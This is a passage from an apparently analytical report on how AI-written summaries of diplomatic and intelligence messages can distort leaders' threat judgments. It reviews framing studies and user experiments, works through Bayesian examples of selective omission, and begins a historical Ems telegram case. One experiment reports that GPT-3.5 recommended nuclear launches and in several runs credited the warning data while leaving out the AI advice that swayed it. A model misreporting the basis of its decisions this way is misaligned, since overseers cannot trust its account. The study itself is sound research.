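A short summary can also take on a point of view that the source's writer or a human editor would have avoided. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2026) examined 15,499 summaries, most of them one sentence long, that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles. They counted a summary as framed if its emphasis, wording or account of who was to blame steered the reader towards one interpretation. For an article about mislabelled meat, the human summary said that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages.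 One system wrote that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal".

Three language models voted on whether each summary was framed, and experts checked 320 of the votes. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" votes and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that had passed as unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the totals. If the models call a share $v$ of a system's summaries framed, the corrected rate is

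$$0.778\,v + 0.163\,(1 - v).$$

A system with 60 framed votes out of 100 therefore gets a rate of 53%. The correction keeps every result between 16% and 78%, so the systems look more alike than they do in the raw votes.

By this measure, people framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those about health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often exceeded the human rate, and nearly all of them did for political news. Small, older systems often stayed below it, partly because their sentences were too poor to contain much framing. Systems with extra training on the BBC's own summaries had rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the versions without it. An agency with a large archive of plain, well-edited digests might get a similar benefit from training a model on them, though the BBC result comes from older systems.

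The study does not distinguish hostile framing from favourable framing, so "a growing scandal" and "a welcome step towards peace" would both count as framed. Its human baseline is not neutral either, because the people it compares with models frame more than half of their own political summaries. Still, the finding fits the interviews. In both cases the summary gives the reader an attitude as well as the facts, and a reader without the source can't tell whose attitude it is.

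### What happens to the naval warning

The tests show fairly clearly that most models make claims firmer or broader far more often than they weaken them. Tone shows no clear pattern, since it becomes harsher or milder by similar amounts. An official can partly correct for the added certainty by assuming that the source may have hedged any flat statement in a digest. The official can't correct for tone in the same way without knowing whether a given digest is too harsh or too mild.

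Whether a more certain summary also sounds more hostile depends on which sentences the sender hedged. In the invented naval message, "We may have to consider further steps" is hedged and the threat to fire is conditional, but "We do not seek war" is neither. Removing hedges and conditions can therefore strengthen only the two threatening sentences, while the reassurance stays the same. If a message contained a firm threat and a tentative offer, removing the hedges would make it sound less hostile, and the reader would expect a concession that the sender had only suggested. Governments probably write the first kind of message more often in a crisis, since a conditional threat and a general wish for peace commit them to little, but this is a guess.

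None of these studies counted how often a model drops an "if". The phrases Du and colleagues searched for don't include the word. The nearest evidence is the dulaglutide summary, which left out the dose and duration for which the claim held. An "if" clause in a threat likewise limits when the threat applies. Models may keep such a clause more often than a "may" because it names concrete things, such as the ships and the closed zone. But it is also longer, so cutting it saves more space.

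The warning is a deterrent threat, which succeeds if nobody fires. Without its "if", it would read as a plan that the other side intends to carry out whatever the official does.

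## Do people judge and decide differently when they read a summary?

The most direct test would be to randomly give officials either an adversary's full message or a summary of it, then compare their decisions. No known published experiment has done this. Researchers have instead studied shoppers who read summaries of product reviews, readers of rewritten news articles, people with medical training who read an AI's analysis of an exam question, and volunteers who saw a computer's warning of a nuclear attack. In most of these experiments, the researchers chose or wrote texts that were slanted or wrong, so the results are better evidence that such texts can change decisions than of how often this happens.

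### Shoppers and product reviews

Alessa and colleagues asked 70 people about products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Some read original customer reviews and others read a language model's summaries. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for readers of the originals, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The summaries also raised the price people were willing to pay by 4.5%.

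*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* reports in its abstract that people were "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary. This should be 32 percentage points, because it is the difference between 84% and 52%. In relative terms, people who read the summaries were 60% more likely to buy.

The researchers chose "examples with extreme framing changes", according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, so neither number measures the effect of an ordinary summary. In each example, the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. In the study's first draft, only about 4% of each model's review summaries had such changes. Shifts from positive to neutral were more common, at 6% to 7% for three of the models and 21% for the fourth.

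If the 4% of summaries raised purchases by 31 points and the rest had no effect, the average rise across all summaries would be about 1.3 points. The shifts from positive to neutral could cancel that out. The experiment is good evidence that a summary with the wrong tone can change a choice, but it doesn't show that summaries generally make people buy more. In their reply to peer reviewers, the researchers acknowledged that they don't know how often behaviour would change in practice.

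The statistical evidence is also a little weaker than it looks. The reported chi-squared value of 78 implies roughly 690 choices, or about ten per person, if the two groups were the same size. The test treats every choice as independent, although choices by the same person are not. The 31-point gap would probably still be statistically significant in a stricter test.

ScienceBlog's *chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* describes the task as a choice between two manufacturers of the same product, such as an electric kettle, where only one of the two reviews had a positive shift. If so, the 52% is close to the 50% expected from people with no preference, and the summary gave them one. Part of the gap may also come from reading a shorter text, whatever its tone.

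One peer reviewer objected that the study had no comparison with human summarizers, who can also make mistakes. For example, Live Science's writer reported that AI "hallucinated 60% of the time when queried about the products", but that rate comes from a separate test about recent news stories, not the products.

### Readers of slanted news

A digest of a diplomatic message resembles a news article more than a product review. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, had language models rewrite real political news in four versions, pairing a neutral or extreme tone with a balanced or one-sided account. They showed each version to about 45 people in the US and the unaltered article to another 45. The readers rated how biased and trustworthy the article was, how much they agreed with it and how it made them feel.

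The extreme tone made readers feel worse and trust the article less. One-sidedness had less consistent effects. Readers saw balanced articles as especially biased when the tone was extreme. The researchers connect this to the hostile media effect, in which committed partisans see even balanced coverage as biased against their side.

The paper is inconsistent about whether extreme tone or one-sidedness mattered more. The abstract emphasizes the harm done by extreme tone, but the introduction describes the effect of tone as minimal and that of one-sidedness as more substantial. Both could be true if tone affected ratings of trust and emotion while one-sidedness affected ratings of perceived bias. The study could also easily have missed moderate effects, because a comparison between two groups of 45 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

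If readers distrust an extreme tone, a digest that exaggerates an adversary's anger may put them on guard, while a calm but one-sided digest may not. But if readers notice one-sidedness more, the calm digest is less dangerous. This experiment can't settle which of these is true, and its participants didn't have to make a decision.

After the readers also learned that a language model had altered the article, their trust rose modestly. They saw the original article at the same stage, so it may have been the original that reassured them, not the disclosure. Still, this result is no reason to expect an "AI generated" label on a digest to make an official more careful.

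In some versions, the model removed quotations, which the researchers had not intended to vary. An official who reads a rewritten statement could likewise miss the adversary's exact words.

### The same facts in different words

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's wording can lead people to a worse decision even when its facts are right. One of their examples shows how hard it is to change only the wording. They present "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects" as two descriptions of the same data, but these are different facts, because a patient who doesn't improve need not suffer an adverse effect.

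In the part of the study with human subjects, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the US medical licensing exam. They gave an answer, read an analysis by one of eight models and could then change their answer. Over 939 trials, the share of correct answers rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. With GPT-5.1, readers switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 25.6% of trials and from the right one to a wrong one in 2.4%. The average rate of right-to-wrong switches across the models was 2.81%.

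In one case, the patient had reported hearing well, but the analysis suggested that earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. The participant abandoned a correct answer because of that possible harm. An official could react similarly to a summary that emphasizes the worst thing an adversary might do.

The participants' explanations are useful, but this part of the study can't show that wording caused the mistakes. The models' analyses differed in their facts as well as their language, and some recommended wrong answers. Readers who had started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 10.3% of the time when the model's answer was wrong, but also 5.6% of the time when it was correct. In the second case, readers may have misunderstood the analysis or had second thoughts. No group answered twice without AI, so the study can't measure how often second thoughts alone lead people to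 switch.

To separate wording from information, Cheng and colleagues compare two readers of the same text. Let $R_\ell$ be the average result of a real reader when the text has wording $\ell$, and $R^*_\ell$ the average result of an ideal reader who uses all the information and isn't swayed by the language. Then

$$\text{loss due to wording} = R^*_\ell - R_\ell.$$

If the ideal reader gets 80 of 100 questions right and the real reader 74, the wording has cost the real reader six answers.

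The researchers simulated both readers with DeepSeek-V3.1, because nobody can recruit an ideal reader. They told one to reason by the rules of probability and the other to show common human biases. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each question, then split its analysis into single claims and had a model rewrite them in neutral language. Every tested model had to work from the same claims. In a second version, each model chose its own facts. The table gives the results for six of the eight models.

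| Model that wrote the text | "Ideal" reader correct, same facts | "Biased" reader correct, same facts | Readers disagreed, same facts | Readers disagreed, model's own facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3% | 91.9% | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.6% | 94.2% | 0.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.2% | 85.9% | 2.8% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.2% | 89.8% | 3.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.1% | 84.8% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
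| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1% | 74.0% | 14.6% | 18.0% |

When Cheng and colleagues held the facts constant, only the small models caused a clear loss. They conclude that language alone can lead people to worse decisions, but this goes beyond their evidence because they held the facts constant only in the experiment without people.

The separation is also imperfect. The "ideal" reader's score ranged from 80.1% to 93.6% across the texts, but it should have stayed about the same if every text contained the same facts and the reader ignored the wording. Either the smaller models lost or garbled some of the facts, or the wording affected the "ideal" reader too.

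The two readers disagreed far more often about the strongest models' texts when those models chose the facts themselves. For GPT-5.1, the disagreement rate rose from 1.1% to 9.9%. If real readers behave at all like the simulated ones, an agency with a strong model should worry more about which facts its digests contain than about how they are phrased.

### A warning that contradicts the evidence

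The study closest to a nuclear crisis is an undergraduate thesis about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other available evidence. Its 113 participants responded to five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first.

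After each of the first four crises, the participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group saw only the indicators. A second group also saw risk assessments that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, though the student had manipulated them. These assessments were reliable in the first four crises. A third group saw similar assessments, but one of the first four was plainly wrong, rating a harmless situation as high risk.

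In the fifth crisis, the AI assessment gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike, although the indicators did not look alarming.

| Group | Share that launched a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

The AI's assessment was supposedly based on the same 25 indicators that the participants could see, so a careful reader with enough time would have learned nothing from it. But the participants had only about four seconds per indicator, so it was understandable to think that a program with four good results had weighed them better. Their mistake was to give the program's assessment more weight than evidence that plainly pointed the other way.

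The percentages fit small groups in which 3 of 34 people launched without AI, 11 of 35 with the reliable AI and 4 of 44 with the AI that had failed. The main result therefore depends on about eight extra launches. The 31.4% launch rate with the reliable AI has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 48%, so "more than three times as many" is only a rough estimate.

Most participants (68%) reported no significant relevant expertise. The experiment also had no group that got the same advice from a person. People might defer just as readily to a 67% figure from a trusted general, in which case the effect would not be specific to machines.

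A digest also differs from what these people read, which included a probability and an instruction to strike. A digest normally has neither, so it should influence its readers less. But the participants could compare the AI's assessment with the indicators. An official who reads a digest instead of the message can't notice if the two contradict each other.

The student also ran the experiment on two language models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, ten times each per condition. In the fifth crisis, neither launched without AI advice. With the reliable AI, GPT-4 launched in four of ten runs and GPT-3.5 in nine. In five of those nine, GPT-3.5 attributed the decision to the early-warning data and didn't mention the AI's advice. Both models are now old, but an agency that plans to have one model check another's warning should test for this.

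### Would a leader react the same way?

Leaders would probably do better than these online survey volunteers. They have more experience, far more reason to pay attention, and staff who can question a warning. They may also be more reluctant than the general public to use nuclear weapons.

That reluctance might stop a president from launching, but the president could still believe the 67% figure and put nuclear forces on alert as a precaution. The other side, which had planned no attack, would see an unprovoked alert and might raise its own alert level. The president's advisers could then read that response as proof that the AI had been right.

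Staff help only if they have sources other than the summary. If a digest leaves out an adversary's offer of talks, ten advisers who have read only that digest can argue about what to do without ever learning of the offer. One adviser who has read the full letter would be more useful than those ten.

Wording can also sway people with political experience. Khatiwada and colleagues cite earlier research in which framing changed politicians' own policy preferences. The effect depended on the strength of the frame, the politicians' prior beliefs and whether they met a competing frame. The paper also cites psychological evidence that negative frames often shift judgments more than positive ones. A summary that strengthens a threat may therefore affect readers more than one that softens it by the same amount.

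Stress and time pressure would probably make leaders more dependent on AI because both impair careful thinking. A real warning system may also combine thousands of indicators, too many for anyone to check. Alessa told UC San Diego that the effect of summaries could be "much more extreme" when more is at stake. Her experiment didn't test that, and high stakes can also make people more careful. In a simulated Taiwan crisis that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, leaders delayed their decisions to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations.

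A long record of success could be more dangerous than stress. The volunteers trusted the program after four good results, while an official may have read digests every day for years. One obvious failure brought the launch rate back to about the level without AI, which is why a later section includes training on failures among the safeguards. But omissions are hardly ever obvious, and an official who never learns what the digests left out will remember hundreds of successes, even if dozens of those digests were misleading.

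Access to the original may also help less than hoped, so a link to the source text at the bottom of a digest may not be enough. Participants in the nuclear experiment had the evidence in front of them, but nearly a third of those with the reliable AI launched anyway.

### Could AI improve a leader's judgment?

Holmes and Wheeler (2024) argue that AI can complement human judgment in a nuclear crisis because its "detached and unemotional analysis" can help leaders understand how the situation looks to the adversary and find ways to show restraint. Frightened people tend to fix on one interpretation of an ambiguous act, and a program that offers others could slow them down. The idea has some practical support. During a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analytic tools reportedly helped clarify activity at Pakistani bases, which made it less likely that anyone would mistake routine movements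 for nuclear preparations.

Other scholars fear that AI will distort judgment in a crisis, especially when it generates scenarios of what an adversary might do next. Repeatedly seeing a vivid scenario can make an unlikely attack seem normal. A model can also describe an ambiguous act so confidently that readers miss the uncertainty. If each side then prepares for the scenario it has read, its preparations seem to confirm the other side's scenario. These scholars add that models learn from a literature full of wars and escalation, because defused crises leave fewer records.

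They suggest that a model might have classified Iran's response to the US strikes in 2025 simply as aggression. Iran attacked a US base in Qatar but took care to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognized the restraint. The worry is plausible, but it is not a test result, and a model with the right context might have recognized the restraint too. The argument is also mainly about generated forecasts, which, unlike a plain summary of a letter, prompt readers to imagine an attack.

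Experiments with ordinary decisions partly support both sides. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 3,793 adults in the UK and US faced four situations that tend to produce errors of judgment, such as spending more on something because of the money already spent. Some participants got no AI advice, some could click for it, some saw it automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect on their decision. The advice reduced errors in some cases, depending on its design and the type of error.

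The medical experiment also favours AI on balance, since GPT-5.1's advice led to nearly 11 helpful switches for every harmful one. If all switches matter equally, the advice does much more good than harm. But if a harmful switch does more than 11 times as much harm as a helpful one does good, the advice is harmful overall, and a wrong decision in a nuclear crisis could easily do that much harm. The model was also far more accurate than the participants. It answered 86.7% of its questions correctly, while the participants answered 45.7% correctly without help. Nobody has shown that a model has a similar advantage over an experienced diplomat in judging what a foreign leader means.

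In the medical experiment, people also saw the full question and committed to an answer before they read the model's analysis, so they already had a judgment for the AI to improve. A minister could likewise read the adversary's letter, form a view and then ask a model what else the letter might mean. A minister who reads only the digest skips the first two steps, so the evidence for AI as a complement doesn't cover that case.

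## How can a digest made only of true statements change a threat estimate?

A leader's threat estimate, the probability they assign to hostile action by an adversary, depends on which reports they have seen. A digest can therefore raise or lower the estimate by including some reports and leaving out others, even if every sentence is true and neutrally worded. A made-up case with ten short reports shows how large this effect can be and how much of it a suspicious reader can undo.

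### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest with odds. If the chance of an attack is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, or 1/9. The rule is then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times L, \qquad L = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no attack})}.$$

The fraction $L$ is the likelihood ratio. Evidence raises the odds of an attack if $L$ is above 1 and lowers them if $L$ is below 1. Odds of $o$ correspond to a probability of $o/(1 + o)$.

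In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA analyst Zlotnick applied the rule to warnings of war. In one example, a foreign country moves troops to a border. If an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, $L$ is 2 and the odds of war double. The analyst only has to judge how well the new report fits each possibility, and the formula updates the odds.

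With several independent reports, the reader multiplies the odds by each report's ratio. Reports are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the adversary is planning an attack, one report doesn't help us predict what another will contain.

### Ten reports from ten bases

Suppose a government puts the chance that its neighbour is planning an attack at 10%. It then receives reports from ten of the neighbour's bases, each describing either unusual activity or a normal day. If the neighbour is planning an attack, each base has a 0.5 chance of unusual activity. If not, the chance is 0.25. A report of unusual activity therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.25, or 2, and a report of a normal day has a ratio of 0.5/0.75, or 2/3.

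Four of the reports are alarming and six are reassuring. An official who reads all ten gets

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2^4 \times \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^6 = \frac{1}{9} \times 16 \times 0.0878 = 0.156,$$

which is a probability of 13.5%. The six quiet bases cancel out most of the alarm from the other four.

A digest with only the four alarming reports omits the factor of 0.0878 from the six reassuring ones. A reader who treats those four as all the evidence gets odds of 16/9, or 1.78, and a probability of 64%. A digest with only the six reassuring reports gives odds of 0.0878/9, or 0.0098, and a probability of 1%. Every statement in either digest could be true. The alarming digest is also the more natural summary, because summaries tend to drop dull facts such as a normal day at a base.

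Now suppose the reader knows that ten reports came in and that the digest always contains the four most alarming. Four alarming reports then prove only that *at least* four of the ten were alarming. If the neighbour is planning an attack, all 1,024 patterns of alarming and reassuring reports are equally likely, and 176 of them have three or fewer alarming reports. The chance of at least four is therefore 848/1,024, or 0.828. If there is no planned attack, the same chance is 0.224. The likelihood ratio is

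$$\frac{0.828}{0.224} = 3.69,$$

which gives odds of 0.41 and a probability of 29%.

To make this correction, the reader needs to know how the reports were selected as well as how many there were. Someone who knows there were ten but believes the four are a random sample will again estimate 64%.

The fully informed sceptic would still estimate 29% if the other six reports had been alarming, although all ten together would then have justified 99%. The sceptic's estimates are right on average for digests of this kind, but the sceptic can't tell from the digest what happened at the six bases it leaves out.

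The one-sentence digest "Four bases report unusual activity and six report nothing unusual" leads to the same threat estimate as reading all ten reports. The chance of exactly four alarming reports is 0.205 with a planned attack and 0.146 without one. The ratio of these chances is 1.40, the same as for the full set of reports.

| What the official reads | What the official assumes | Likelihood ratio | Estimate |
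|---|---|---|---|
| All ten reports | | 1.40 | 13.5% |
| Four alarming reports | This is all the evidence | 16 | 64% |
| Six reassuring reports | This is all the evidence | 0.088 | 1% |
| Four alarming reports | These are the four most alarming of ten | 3.69 | 29% |
| Six reassuring reports | These are the six most reassuring of ten | 0.41 | 4% |
| "Four alarming, six reassuring" | | 1.40 | 13.5% |

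Tallying the reports works well in this example because all the alarming reports are equally strong, and so are all the reassuring ones. In practice, a single report of submarines leaving port could outweigh six reports of quiet airfields. The example also assumes that the reports are independent, which may not hold. If all four alarming reports described the same exercise, they would count as one, and the alarming digest would justify an estimate of only 18%. But the reader would need to know that they described the same exercise, and a digest can leave that out too.

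People also tend to move less than the formula requires. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes experiments at the University of Michigan in which volunteers judged how well a series of events fitted several possible wars and a peaceful outcome. When their judgments implied odds of 19 to 1 for war, they typically gave 2 to 1, and when their judgments implied 19 to 1 for peace, they gave about 6 to 1. An official who read the alarming digest might therefore give a probability well below 64%. The figures in the table show what a consistent reader would conclude from each text and do not predict what any particular minister would think.

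### Why silence can give a sender away

According to a well-known argument, selection of this kind shouldn't work at all. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples and know the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie.

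If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume that the box is empty. Any seller with at least one apple therefore does best by labelling the box with the true number. Economists call this unravelling, because buyers can use the same reasoning to work out the number behind any vague label.

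Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. Let $v(x)$ be the quality a buyer would expect after seeing all the data $x$, and $e(x)$ the quality the buyer expects after hearing what the salesman chooses to report. The salesman can always show everything, and would do so if hiding data lowered the buyer's estimate, so $e(x)$ is at least $v(x)$ for every $x$. But a buyer who understands the salesman's tactics isn't fooled on average, so $e$ and $v$ have the same average. Since $e$ is never below $v$ and their averages are equal, the two must be equal every time, and the salesman gains nothing by hiding data.

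Suppose the writer of the digest on the ten bases wants to raise the alarm, has room for all ten reports, and includes only four. A reader who knows this can use the argument to infer that the other six reports are reassuring, because the writer would have included any that were alarming. The estimate is then 13.5%.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only $k$ pieces of data. The salesman then shows the $k$ most favourable, and the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The official who reached 29% is in the buyer's position. A length limit, which every digest has, is therefore enough to stop the unravelling even when the reader is perfectly sceptical.

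### Why a leader can't rely on unravelling

The apple buyers know how much there is to know, because they can see how many apples the box could hold and they know that the seller has counted them. Milgrom likewise assumes that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something. He suggests treating the amount of data as random and impossible to verify, but does not explore that case.

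A leader rarely knows how many reports a model received. The same digest of four alarming reports supports very different conclusions depending on that number.

| Reports the model received | Estimate for a reader who knows the number |
|---|---|
| 4 | 64% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 12.5% |
| 40 | 10% |

With 40 reports, at least four will almost certainly be alarming whether or not the neighbour is planning anything, so the digest is almost worthless as evidence. A reader who doesn't know whether there were 4 reports or 40 can't tell whether to take the digest seriously.

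Buyers also know that a salesman wants a higher price, so they can assume that anything he leaves out would lower it. But a model that drops six quiet bases may just be making the text short and readable. An official who assumed that omissions were always good news would be too calm when the model had dropped a warning, and one who assumed they were always bad news would suspect an attack whenever a digest was short.

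Grossman limits his result to facts that are easy to communicate and check. He points out that a doctor might have to give a patient four years of medical school to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. Some intelligence is just as hard to communicate, because an expert's reading of a small gesture can rest on years of experience that won't fit in even an honest digest. A digest is also harder to check than a box of apples. The buyer eventually opens the box and counts the apples, but after a crisis few people go back to count the reports that a digest left out.

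The argument also holds only if the reader is suspicious enough about what is left out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game where senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the missing information unless they got repeated feedback.

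Advisers and high stakes might make a leader more suspicious than these players, but the reader of a digest rarely learns what it left out.

### Persuading a reader who knows the rule

Publishing the selection rule, for instance by printing the model's instructions at the top of the digest, helps but does not fully solve the problem. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone who controls what a reader learns can influence even a perfectly rational reader who knows exactly how the information is selected.

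"Bayesian Persuasion" uses the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. She convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she acquits everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30.

The prosecutor gets more convictions with a less revealing investigation, whose result he must report in full. He designs it so that all 30 guilty defendants look guilty, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 who look guilty are guilty, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge knows that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty and reasons correctly, but she still convicts 60.

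Bayes' rule constrains the prosecutor because the judge's estimates must average out to the 30% she started with. She estimates a 50% chance of guilt for 60 defendants and 0% for the other 40, which averages 30%. The prosecutor can't raise that average, but he can distribute her suspicion so that her estimates for as many defendants as possible reach the threshold at which she acts. If a reader starts at probability $p$ and acts at a higher probability $t$, the largest share of cases in which a sender like this can get the reader to act is $p/t$. For the judge, this is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

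The ten bases show the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose a leader puts forces on alert whenever the estimate reaches 25%. If the leader reads all ten reports, five must be alarming to reach 25%, which happens 13% of the time. If the leader sees only the four most alarming reports and knows they were selected that way, four alarming reports are enough to raise the estimate to 29%, which happens 28% of the time. The digest more than doubles the number of alerts even though the leader knows exactly how it works.

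A reader who doesn't know the rule is much worse off. If an official treats every such digest as the whole evidence, their estimates of the chance of an attack average 32%, although an attack is planned in only 10% of cases. Disclosing the rule therefore removes the general bias towards fear, but the choice of rule still affects how often the leader acts.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't conceal a result once it is known. Their theory therefore fits a standing instruction, such as "always show the four most alarming reports", better than it fits a writer who reads the reports and then decides what to drop. It also assumes that the reader can list the possible states of the world and give each a probability. One objection, raised in a LessWrong discussion also titled *Bayesian persuasion*, is that such a list is practically impossible in most cases. The objection is weaker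 for a narrow question such as whether an attack is coming, but a leader also has to consider blockades, bluffs and accidents.

### Order, repetition and emphasis

A digest can mislead through the order of its reports, even if it contains all ten. An ideal reader would reach the same estimate in any order, because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. But what people already believe affects which reports they trust, so order can change a human reader's estimate. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees who said in 1962 that they had seen objects like missiles near Havana. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish found the refugees hard to believe.

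His other article includes a way to put a number on this. If a report has reliability $r$, between 0 and 1, the reader uses $L^r$ in place of $L$. This is a convenient approximation for reports that may have no basis in fact. Suppose a reader fully trusts whatever comes first and gives later reports that contradict it a reliability of only 0.5. With the four alarming reports first, the odds are

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2^4 \times \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{6 \times 0.5} = 0.527,$$

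or 34.5%. With the six reassuring reports first, the same reader ends up at 3.8%. The reliability of 0.5 is an assumption, and real readers may be fairer, but the two digests would contain identical sentences.

Repetition can make one piece of evidence look like several. If the digest of all ten reports mentions one alarming base in the headline, in the chronology and again in the assessment, a hurried reader may count it three times. Counting it three times multiplies the correct odds by 4 and raises the estimate from 13.5% to 38%. Analysts in the CIA's 1967 experiments with Bayes' rule had to guard against this mistake. Zlotnick explains that they treated several reports of one event, or several broadcasts on the same propaganda theme, as a single unit of evidence. They used the number of reports only to judge how reliable the evidence was. The reader of a digest often can't apply this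 rule, because they can't tell whether three mentions of a missile come from three witnesses or from one.

Emphasis can do the opposite and make several pieces of evidence look like one. A digest might give each alarming base its own sentence and then add, "Activity elsewhere was normal." The digest is true and covers all ten bases. But a reader who treats the last sentence as one reassuring report instead of six gets odds of $\frac{1}{9} \times 16 \times \frac{2}{3}$, or 1.19, and a probability of 54%. Most editors would think the sentence a sensible way to save space, though including the number six would add only one word.

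### Why checking each sentence doesn't help

All four claims in the alarming digest and all six in the reassuring one pass a claim-by-claim check for fabrications, so both digests get a perfect score. But a reader who treats a digest as all the evidence would get a threat estimate of 64% from the alarming one and 1% from the reassuring one.

A better checker of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because the false belief never appears in the digest. The reader forms it by assuming that the four reports are all there is. If the digest included the sentence "No other bases reported", the checker could compare it with the source and mark it as false.

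Checking whether each sentence is true also fails to catch changes in order, repetition and emphasis, because a true sentence remains true when it is moved to the top or repeated. A true statement such as "Activity elsewhere was normal" would also pass the check.

### A small tilt every day

An official might become suspicious of one badly unbalanced digest but is less likely to notice a slight imbalance that recurs every day. The slight imbalance can eventually have a larger effect, because each day's estimate starts from the previous day's conclusion. In the CIA's experiments, a computer likewise stored each new estimate as the prior odds for the next piece of evidence.

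In a test that replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis, the odds that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba started at 1 to 10 in January 1962, reached 1 to 3 in mid-September, and were even by the end of the first week of October. This tenfold rise did not require any single item to be decisive.

The same arithmetic applies to errors. Suppose that the full evidence on each day is neutral, but the digest leaves out one mildly reassuring detail and so multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.1. Starting from 1/9, the odds after $n$ days are

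$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1.1^n.$$

Although nothing has happened, the estimate rises from 10% to 10.9% after one day, a change nobody would notice. It reaches 30% after two weeks and 66% after 30 days.

Even minor omissions can produce such a tilt if they accumulate. One item in the Cuban test, signs of friction between Havana and Moscow, was evidence against missile shipments. The analysts considered it only slightly informative, giving it a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1.2 and a reliability of 0.8, for a combined factor of 0.86. If a digest left out one new item of that strength every day, an official whose estimate started at 10% would pass 50% on the sixteenth day.

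Random errors are much less dangerous. If each day's digest were equally likely to multiply or divide the odds by 1.1, the estimate after 30 days would typically be between about 6% and 16%.

A tilt does not build up if an official judges each digest afresh, without carrying over yesterday's estimate. The estimate then stays at 10.9%. Strong evidence can also outweigh a tilt. If no attack is planned, a single report from a base in the earlier example lowers the odds by about 12% on average, more than enough to cancel a daily factor of 1.1. A small tilt does most harm when there is little real news, as in the Cuban test. Zlotnick notes that intelligence collection was massive but covered comparatively few subjects, so analysts had few separate pieces of evidence.

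But even when there are many reports, a digest can mislead if it selects heavily from them. Suppose ten new reports arrive every day, no attack is planned, and the official sees only the four most alarming and believes there were no others. On a typical day, the full set would divide the official's odds of an attack by 3.7, while the digest multiplies them by 2.75. After three such days, the digest has raised the official's estimate from 10% to 70%.

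Zlotnick points out that governments change their minds, so a report about an adversary's policy in January is a weaker guide to its policy in February. He concludes that analysts must review all the evidence from time to time to see what is still valid. An official who kept only the digests can't do this, because the digests list the same four bases each day and omit the other six.

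## Have shortened messages misled governments before?

Governments acted on misleading shortened messages long before computers could produce them. In the four cases below, people did the shortening, and enough of the fuller record is now public to show what they cut. The cases also show how much the cuts mattered to leaders who often wanted to act anyway. But historians study these cases because a war followed, so we can't use them to estimate how often human editing does harm.

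### The Ems telegram, July 1870

In 1870 Spain offered its throne to Prince Leopold of Hohenzollern, a relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia. France protested, and the prince withdrew. The French ambassador, Count Benedetti, then approached Wilhelm in the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise never to support such a candidacy again. Wilhelm refused. Heinrich Abeken, an official travelling with the king, telegraphed an account to Otto von Bismarck, who led the Prussian government. The king had left Bismarck free to publish the account, and Bismarck shortened it before giving it to the newspapers.

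*Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch* prints both texts in English. Abeken's telegram has about 240 words and the published version 105. In the original, the king tells Benedetti that he has no news from the prince yet. When the news arrives, he decides not to see the ambassador again, partly because of the demand and partly because his advisers recommend it. He sends an adjutant to say that the prince has confirmed the withdrawal and that the king has nothing further to say.

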